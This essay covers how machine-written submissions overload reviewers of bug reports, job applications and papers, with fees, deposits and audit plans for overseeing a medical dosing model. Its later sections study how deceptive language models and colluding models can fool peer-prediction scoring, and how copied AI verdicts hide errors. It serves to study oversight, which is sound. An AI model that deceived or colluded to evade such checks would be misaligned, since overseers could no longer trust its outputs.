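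Many of the reports that don't describe a vulnerability are still useful. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that about 43% describe an ordinary bug. In a scan with a tool from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, curl's maintainers judged 5 of 45 findings to be vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Anthropic's scanner also led to the discovery of one of curl's worst flaws in a long time.

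The project first looked for ways to reject false reports, but it now receives more valid ones than it can handle. The maintainers stopped accepting security reports for all of July 2026. Since 26 October, they have required people to report less serious flaws publicly, where others can help assess them. According to daniel.haxx.se, this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws.

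### Why the reader falls behind

Suppose a correct report earns $500 and takes $50 worth of time to write. Only people with more than a 10% chance of being right gain by submitting. If a model cuts that to $5, anyone with more than a 1% chance gains. The reader may still need an hour for each report, but that hour doesn't reduce the submitter's gain, so the submitter has no reason to consider it.

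On Freelancer.com, the average number of applications per coding job rose from 29 to 63 after ChatGPT's release. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 12 applications per job before the release and 17 after, which was a smaller share of the total. At ICLR, an author could add an invented reference in seconds, but at least three people checked each paper that the conference's software flagged for invented references.

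Software may reduce the reader's work too. HackerOne has introduced automated checking of reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. But automated findings can also create work. In May, a scan of curl by Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the security team took hours to establish that only one was real.

A less laborious solution is to ask for evidence that is quick to check. Stenberg asks reporters for a short script that triggers the flaw, so that maintainers can run it instead of reasoning through a long description. Running the script exposes reports of faults that don't exist, but it doesn't settle whether the behaviour is a vulnerability, because the script may only demonstrate something the documentation already warns about.

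### Fees and deposits

An entry fee makes submitters pay for some of the time spent reading their submissions. If the reward is $500 and writing a report takes $5 worth of time, someone with a 5% chance of being right expects to gain $20 before the fee, so a fee just over $20 deters them. Someone with a 60% chance expects to gain $295 before the fee and still submits, but they have to pay it every time, even when their report is correct.

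A refundable deposit costs good submitters less. Let D be a deposit that the reader returns only if the report is right. The expected gain is

p × 500 − 5 − (1 − p) × D,

where p is the chance of being right. At p = 5%, this becomes negative once D exceeds about $21. At p = 60%, it stays positive until D reaches about $737. Any deposit between the two stops the first person and keeps the second. At $22, the better submitter loses only $8.80 in deposits on average.

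The deposit needed depends on the reward. With a $10,000 reward, it would have to exceed $521 to deter the person with a 5% chance. With no reward, as at curl now, even the person with a 60% chance would expect to lose money, and the deposit would deter anyone who reports flaws mainly for the satisfaction of helping.

The requester also has to decide which reports count as correct. With a $500 reward for vulnerabilities, a reporter with a 15% chance of finding one would refuse any deposit above $82. But if that reporter also has a 43% chance of finding an ordinary bug, and the requester refunds the deposit for those too, the limit rises to about $167. A $100 deposit would therefore turn away this useful reporter unless ordinary bugs also qualified for a refund.

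Deposits can also lead to disputes, since the organisation that judges a report may keep the money. In February 2026, a reporter challenged curl's decision not to classify a bug as a vulnerability, even though no deposit was involved. The outside body responsible for such disputes took until 24 June to rule in curl's favour.

In hiring, neither a fee nor a deposit works as well, because the employer can't easily check an application. If the employer can't tell able applicants from others, both have about the same chance of winning at a given price, so a fee deters both equally. After ChatGPT's release, the average winning bid on Freelancer.com was $108 and each job drew 63 applications, so the average application brought in at most $1.72. A higher fee than that would deter the average applicant until enough others had dropped out, but it wouldn't select the able ones. A deposit could select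 them only if the employer waited to see the finished work before returning it.

ICML's rule works like a deposit, except that reviewers risk their papers instead of money. Authors must name a qualified reviewer with each submission, and ICML may reject the papers of reviewers who neglect their duties. The harm from a rejection far outweighs the time a researcher saves by copying a review. Even so, 398 people with papers at stake broke a ban they had accepted, perhaps because they thought nobody would notice. The penalty also affects co-authors who may have had no part in the review.

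### Limits, reputation and invitations

A limit on submissions protects the reader only if people can't easily get around it. Freelancer.com already limited free members to 6 applications a month, but members who paid $8.95 could send 100, at about 9 cents each. That plan also included the AI writing tool, which made it easier to use all 100.

A tighter limit on applications per worker would not have prevented most of the growth in coding applications. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the number of workers who applied rose by 46% after ChatGPT's release, while applications per worker rose by 23%. Bugcrowd, another bug bounty platform, has tightened its rate controls because bulk submissions take its staff's time away from legitimate ones. Such controls can limit how many reports each person sends, but not how many people send them.

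Reputation systems favour people whose earlier submissions were good, and a model can't produce a work history as quickly as a letter. But most of curl's reports come from first-time reporters, so favouring known reporters would exclude many of the people who find real flaws. Reporters could also earn a good reputation through careful work and later send in machine-written guesses, at least until their reputation suffered.

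Invitations limit the number of submissions and make it easier to hold people responsible for them. Sophos' *bug bounties in the mythos era* describes how the security company ran private programmes in 2015 and 2016 before opening one to the public in 2017. The public programme has paid for 1,343 of 7,091 submissions, or 19%, so most reports were already unsuccessful before models could write them. A company that returned to invitations would have much less to read but would miss flaws found by people it hadn't thought to invite.

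An invitation doesn't guarantee honest work either. Conferences know who their reviewers are and can exclude them from future reviewing, yet Pangram classified a fifth of ICLR's reviews as machine-written.

### When ignoring the letter works as well

Qian and Yu use a model to study when an employer should demand written material at all. The employer can see part of an applicant's quality, such as work history, and has to infer the rest from a report. Applicants can exaggerate in the report, some more easily than others. Qian and Yu look for the hiring rule that produces the best matches after subtracting the resources applicants use to exaggerate.

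Suppose a job is worth 1 to each applicant, and the employer can't see applicants' true quality but requires them to report a quality of at least 10. An applicant exaggerates by the difference between 10 and her true quality. To find the cost to her, divide that difference by her skill at exaggerating and square the result. Someone with a quality of 8 and a skill of 1 doesn't apply, because the cost would be 2² = 4, more than the job is worth. Someone with a quality of 2 and a skill of 10 has a cost of only 0.8² = 0.64, so she applies and gets the job despite being the worse applicant.

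Qian and Yu prove that as this skill varies more among applicants with the same visible record, the best of all the rules an employer could choose, including those that use lotteries, approaches ranking by the visible record alone. Ranking by record puts no burden on applicants. An employer that ignores the burden on applicants may demand reports that cancel out almost all of the job's value to them without improving its choice.

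For cases before that limit, they propose two routes. The employer hires applicants with strong records directly and offers some of the others an optional, demanding report. In the example, suppose nobody's skill exceeds 10 and the employer requires a report of 15. An applicant with a quality of 2 would face a cost of at least 1.69 and gives up. One with a quality of 8 and a skill of 10 faces a cost of 0.49 and is hired. The report still excludes able people who are bad at exaggerating, but it lets the employer find a few whom their records would have ruled out. As skill at exaggerating varies more, the share of jobs filled through the report shrinks towards zero.

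The proof assumes that skill at exaggerating is unrelated to hidden quality among people with the same record. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most, which fits this assumption poorly. If Galdin and Silbert's 3% is right, records are also weak evidence of quality, so an employer that ranks by record alone avoids wasted effort but still knows little about the applicants it chooses.

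Employers could instead run supervised work trials to get better evidence. Vaccari shows that this can backfire when a single company sells AI assistance. As trials get longer, the company may stop selling to able applicants and start selling to less able ones, who use the tool to match the able applicants' written work. The employer can then know less than before. If two or more companies offer the same tool, competition lowers its price to cost, and applicants' choices reveal their ability again.

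Making AI more expensive also has uncertain effects. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, the most able workers don't buy machine output, but unless it is very cheap, they work harder than they did before AI to stay ahead of workers who buy it. A tax on machine output can save resources when the output is useful only as a signal. In other cases, the tax reduces useful output and leads people who already work too hard to work even harder.

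The test itself may also need to change. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) divides effort into a routine part, which AI makes more productive, and a creative part, which depends on a person's expertise. Judging people by results works while the creative part matters enough. Once AI is good enough at the routine part, everyone relies on it and their results no longer distinguish them. The paper therefore recommends tests that call for judgement, with larger prizes for the best entries.

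They checked the model on nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle, a site that runs data science competitions. Stronger competitors used more creative techniques than weaker competitors, but about the same number of routine techniques. These competitions took place before ChatGPT, so they support only the prediction for weak AI. The model also assumes that AI doesn't help with the creative part. Finding a serious flaw in curl used to take an expert's judgement, and an employer that had used this task to test creativity would now need a different one.

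## A worked plan for training data and oversight

Suppose a company has built a medical model that recommends drug doses, and wants pharmacists to judge whether the model's answers are acceptable. It will use the judgments to train the next version and to decide whether to release this one. It has $50,000 for 1,000 judgments, with three people judging each answer. The figures in this plan are illustrative, and a real company should replace them with results from a small pilot.

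Ten pharmacists each judge 100 answers. Ninety are the model's answers to new cases, so the group judges 300 of these answers in total, three times each. The other ten come from a pool of 25 known-answer items. Each known-answer item goes to four pharmacists, so it doesn't stand out.

| Step | Choice | Cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the purpose | Find errors that this model and similar models miss | $500 | Staff disagree about whether a sample judgment is usable |
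| Collect machine answers | Four models, including the one under review, judge every answer three times | $400 | Pharmacists share mistakes that none of the four made |
| Choose known-answer items | Two senior pharmacists solve 40 candidates from scratch, and the company keeps 25 | $4,800 | Models judge more than 60% of them correctly |
| Set pay | $10 per judgment at once and $20 more after the checks | $30,000 | Good pharmacists turn the work down |
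| Supervise | Watch 40 of each person's 100 judgments, chosen at random | $1,000 | Objections are much rarer at home |
| Score | Use conditioned scores to decide whom to check next | $500 | Scores contradict the known-answer results |
| Audit | Senior pharmacists judge 60 random answers and every other answer that drew an objection | $8,500 | Two or more errors among answers that all three people approved |
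| Discard | Remove work only after a conversation, and pay for replacements | $4,300 | The conclusions depend on whose work the company removed |

Everything except the pharmacists' pay comes to 40% of the budget. A company with less money should buy fewer judgments instead of dropping the checks, because 1,000 unchecked judgments might all come from one chatbot.

### When agreement looks like confirmation

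The company is paying reviewers to catch its model's mistakes. The most dangerous failure is for a reviewer to copy from a related model, such as a chatbot built on the same underlying system, because that chatbot will tend to approve the answers that the reviewed model got wrong.

Suppose 30 of the 300 answers are wrong. An honest pharmacist flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the acceptable ones. The related chatbot flags 20% of the wrong answers and 2% of the acceptable ones. The table compares three honest pharmacists, who make their mistakes independently, with three people who all copy the chatbot.

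| | Honest pharmacists | Copyists |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on which all three agree | 69% | 100% |
| Wrong answers that draw at least one objection | 29 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Answers with an objection that really are wrong | 29% | 53% |
| Chance that a unanimously approved answer is wrong | 0.4% | 8.3% |

The copyists' approval barely changes the original 10% chance of error, although they look like the better team because they never disagree with each other and more of their objections turn out to be justified. A company that took them for independent reviewers would expect about one error among the approved answers, but there are 24. If it then trained the next model on these labels, it would reward those 24 errors.

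Auditing only disputed answers would make this worse, because it would confirm that the copyists object for good reasons, so the company has to audit some approvals too. In a random sample of 60 answers, an honest team would approve about 40 unanimously, and the chance that two or more of those were wrong would be only about 1%. If everyone had copied, the chance of finding at least two wrong approvals would be 96%. The senior pharmacists who do the audit shouldn't see how the others voted, and they should work under supervision, since an auditor who copies the same chatbot would confirm its mistakes.

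Because of the same danger, the four models sampled should include the one under review and its closest relatives. Sampling a model unrelated to the one a person copied does little to lower that person's conditioned score. At ten cents a call, three verdicts from each of the four models on all 325 items cost $390.

### Checking the answer key

The known-answer items should include wrong answers that related models approve and good answers that they reject. For example, each pharmacist might get six wrong answers and four good ones, with a pass mark of seven, so that anyone who rejects everything or approves everything fails. But choosing items where the models' verdicts differ from the answer key also picks up items where the key is wrong, and recent audits have found a surprising number of these in tests that experts wrote.

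The audit most relevant to this plan concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Three experts independently reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked any problem the engineers reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, mostly tests that rejected correct programs or required features the task hadn't mentioned. Even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, about 16% of the set was faulty after three expert reviews.

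Its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, did no better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before they saw the software's analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200.

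In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) matched questions from six tests with physicists who knew the subfield. The physicists first decided whether the question had a clear answer and whether the key was right, and only then whether the model was wrong. The model had failed every attempt at 98 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The physicists blamed the question or its key in 86 of those cases, the grading in 4 and the model in 8. Across all six tests, 19 of 308 apparent errors were real.

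Some of these faults were easy to overlook. One question didn't specify a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four. In another test, a grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the equivalent √6P/18. The physicists also saw the model's responses, and a well-argued response may have persuaded them in some doubtful cases.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* found a much smaller share of faulty physics questions in the same exam. This may be partly because Ansari and colleagues also counted missing assumptions and focused on questions the model always failed. Estimates for other subjects vary too. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit by the company FutureHouse, while Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later put the figure at 18%.

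The exam's rules help explain the errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that accepted only questions leading models had failed and offered prizes of up to $5,000. A question with a wrong answer key passed easily, because a model's correct answer was counted as a failure. According to The Decoder, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully.

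The most thorough recheck of the whole exam is *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts reviewed the results. Of 2,500 items, 668 were sound as released. Two teams independently proposed repairs for the faulty ones, which fixed 1,143. The other 689 remained uncertain, often because nobody available had the necessary expertise. Models scored only 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, so many of the repairs probably didn't change which answer was right.

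Rechecking only the items on which models disagree with the key saves money, but it misses mistakes that the key and the models share. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on Islamic scholarship, used warning signs of this kind to select 462 questions, and experts corrected 112 of them. Those 112 were 3.2% of the test, but this isn't an estimate of its error rate, because the experts didn't recheck the other questions. *BioEVAL* (2026) also rechecked questions that nearly every model answered correctly, and required at least three votes with two-thirds agreement. Its reviewers belonged to the group that had written the test and may have known whose question they were judging.

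In the dose plan, two senior pharmacists therefore solve each candidate separately before they see the key. At $60 per solution, the 80 solutions for 40 candidates cost $4,800. The company keeps 25 candidates for which both pharmacists' answers match the key. If it can't find 25, it should look for more cases instead of deciding the doubtful ones by majority vote.

### Pay, supervision and what to discard

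Each pharmacist gets $1,000 for the batch immediately and $2,000 more after passing the known-answer check. Suppose doing the work takes $1,200 more in effort than copying a model's answers, and a careful pharmacist passes 98.7% of the time. Copying is then more profitable if a copyist's chance of passing exceeds 39%. This happens once models judge slightly more than 60% of the known-answer items correctly, so the company should replace the items well before then. It could also make more of the pay depend on the check, but good pharmacists might refuse to wait for most of their money.

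Even if all ten reviewers are honest, there is a 12% chance that at least one fails the check through bad luck. The company should therefore discuss particular cases with any reviewer who fails before withholding anything.

The company chooses at random which 40 judgments each pharmacist makes on a shared screen. If these take ten hours and one supervisor watches five people at a time for $50 an hour, the sessions cost $1,000. Honest pharmacists object to 16% of the model's answers, while people who copy the related chatbot object to about 4%, so a fall in objections when the pharmacists work at home is a useful warning. Comparing each person's judgments with the chatbot's is a more sensitive test. An honest pharmacist agrees with the chatbot 83% of the time, so a rise to 98% at home would be about 2.4 standard errors.

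The conditioned scores are weaker evidence here because most answers are acceptable and objections are rare. Over 90 answers, an honest pharmacist's expected score is less than two standard errors above a copyist's, so the company uses the scores only to choose whom to talk to next.

If a pharmacist fails both the known-answer check and the conversation, the company discards the judgments made at home and keeps the supervised ones. Replacing 60 judgments costs $1,800. The company shouldn't discard a judgment just because it differs from the other two pharmacists' judgments. In the example, about 71 answers draw exactly one objection. Only 6 of those answers are wrong, but a majority vote would miss all 6, which are a fifth of the errors that the honest team finds.

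### Reviewers who work with AI help

The company could make reviewing faster by showing the pharmacists an AI system's verdict on each answer. Whether this improves oversight depends on what people do when the verdict is wrong.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025), people recruited online checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and the majority view of several people was correct on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were correct on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

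Jain and colleagues then gave people ten kinds of help with the sentences the AI was unsure about. The AI's explanations, verdicts and stated confidence led people to rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. But this benefit disappeared as people gained practice, and the kinds of help that pushed people towards an answer began to reduce accuracy. A company that gives reviewers such help should keep testing it, for example by withholding it on half of the items whose answers are already known.

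Sending people only the uncertain cases saves money but misses many errors. By these figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in sentences it was confident about, which no person would have reviewed. A dose model may be just as confident about a mistake that related models also make, which is another reason to audit approvals at random.

The gains were smaller on a broader set of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave 1,886 questions from nine sources to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect choices between their answers could have added that much to the model's accuracy. But choosing by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

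On the questions where the model was least confident, participants could also see its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points where the model's suggestion was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Xu and colleagues also split questions into parts and gave people the parts on which the model was unsure. This helped with some reading and research questions but not with detecting deception, the task closest to catching a model that conceals something.

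People don't always defer to bad advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked whether court filings met legal requirements. Alone, they were less accurate than the AI assistant. With its help, they accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and its correct recommendations helped them more than its wrong ones hurt them. None of these studies tested pharmacists, who may be better at resisting bad advice about drugs than online participants are at resisting it about unfamiliar subjects.

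Reviewers also have less reason to check an AI's answers carefully as the AI improves. In Huang and colleagues' model of delegation, the benefit of checking is proportional to the machine's error rate. If that rate falls from 35% to 5%, an hour of checking has to be seven times as effective before a rational worker starts checking. Known-answer items that contain errors counteract this by giving reviewers more mistakes to find. In the dose plan, they raise the share of wrong answers in each batch from 10% to 15%.

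The pharmacists should therefore record a judgment before seeing any AI verdict. If the company wants to offer help, it can then show them sources and let them revise. By keeping both judgments, the company can see how often the help changed their minds and, on the known-answer items, whether the revised judgments were more accurate.

### Preference labels, written solutions and forecasts

If the company instead asks patients which of two explanations they prefer, there is no answer key and no reason for a senior pharmacist to overrule them. Dropping the known-answer items and the audit saves $13,300, enough for about 440 more judgments. The extra judgments are valuable because three votes are a poor measure of a divided population. If 60% of patients prefer the first explanation, a majority of three will choose it only 65% of the time. The company should record every vote, not just the winner.

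Repeating some comparisons with the two explanations in reverse order can reveal patients who are guessing but not those who copy a chatbot, so more of the money should go to supervised sessions. The main warning sign of copying is that a patient agrees with the chatbot much more often at home than in supervised sessions. A patient who often disagrees with the other patients may have unusual tastes.

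Written solutions take longer, so the same $30,000 buys far fewer of them, 125 at $240 each. It is better to have two experts solve each of 62 problems than to have one expert solve each of 125 and others skim the results. The second expert shouldn't see the first one's answer, and the company should pay in full only after the two answers agree or a third expert settles the difference. Paying for every problem that models fail would repeat the mistake of the exam contest. If second solvers keep asking for missing assumptions, the problems aren't ready to use.

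*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) supports asking for the full solution even if the company needs only the final answer. Contributors to that test had to write out their derivations, and several found mistakes in their answers while doing so. Many also revised their questions after reading the models' replies. This can improve a question, but the company should record the expert's original answer before the expert sees any replies, or it won't know whether the revision came from the expert or the model.

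With forecasts, the outcomes replace both the senior pharmacists and the answer key. The company collects each expert's forecast before showing them the machine's, and pays for improvement over the machine's forecast. In the drug trial example, distinguishing a specialist from a copyist took about 68 resolved questions, so 100 forecasts per person would be enough if most resolve. The money saved on the audit can cover losses that experts would otherwise refuse to risk. An expert whose average improvement is still close to zero after 70 results probably adds little to the machine's forecast. Supervision is less important here, unless the company also needs to know where the forecasts came from.

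### Using models to check other models

All these plans depend on people who are expensive and slow. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen try to evaluate models with very little human help by applying peer prediction to the models themselves.

Each round has three roles. The source is the model whose answer earns the score, and the target is another model that answered the same question. The third model, which they call the expert, estimates how probable the target's answer is, first without the source's answer and then with it. The source scores

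log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

For example, if the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the source scores 0.69. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the source scores −0.69. The models take turns as source and target. The expert gets its own score under a logarithmic scoring rule. It doesn't have to know the correct answer, and in these experiments it was often a tiny model that could answer few of the questions.

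Qiu, Carroll and Allen tested whether peer prediction scores could make a model more truthful. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 0.135 billion parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

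Peer prediction also worked when the expert was far weaker than the models it evaluated. It separated honest from deceptive answers better as the size gap grew, including when the evaluated model was over 100 times larger. Direct judges did worse than chance when a deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. The proposed explanation is that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, so the source's answer changes its estimates little. A weak expert must rely on the source, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one misleads it badly.

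The results varied greatly between combinations of models. An expert with 0.36 billion parameters scored the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter model higher on 80% of questions. Another expert, with 3 billion parameters, scored the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family higher on only 44%, which is below chance. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied by subject, from about 0.8 in biology and mathematics to close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Most of the deception came from instructions to deceive, though a model that had become misleading through ordinary training showed a similar pattern.

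Qiu, Carroll and Allen's main theorem shows that honest answers are an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. It assumes that all the models, including the expert, share the same beliefs about how the answers relate to each other. A second theorem allows their beliefs to differ within limits, but needs many participants and many experts from the same population. Suppose one answer can change the probability of another by a factor of at most 2.7, and the models' beliefs differ by at most the same factor. To ensure with 95% confidence that no model can gain more than 0.1 by departing from honesty on a question with four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its success is evidence about those models and doesn't follow from the theorem.

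Neither theorem covers models that deceive together. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers were rewarded more than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. Deception was less successful with a much smaller expert, though not in every comparison.

Collusion resembles the problem of the copied reviews. If a company fills the group with models related to the one under review, and they all mislead in the same way, their answers will predict one another well. Even without deception, if the models all mistake a dangerous dose for a safe one, each answer still helps to predict the others, and the mistake can earn a high score.

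Peer prediction can therefore reduce how many answers people have to judge, but people still have to make decisions that need expertise. Qiu, Carroll and Allen recommend trying several models as the expert on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that performs best. People have to supply those answers, choose participants that aren't all related, and repeat the test for each subject and whenever the models change.

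In the dose plan, answers senior pharmacists have already audited could serve this purpose. With 100 of them, the company could easily tell an expert model that prefers the honest answer 80% of the time from one that chooses at random. The set should include mistakes that several related models share, because a method that detects deliberate deception may still reward them. For questions that even the senior pharmacists can't answer, the company would have to assume that the expert model works as well as it does on questions they can answer.
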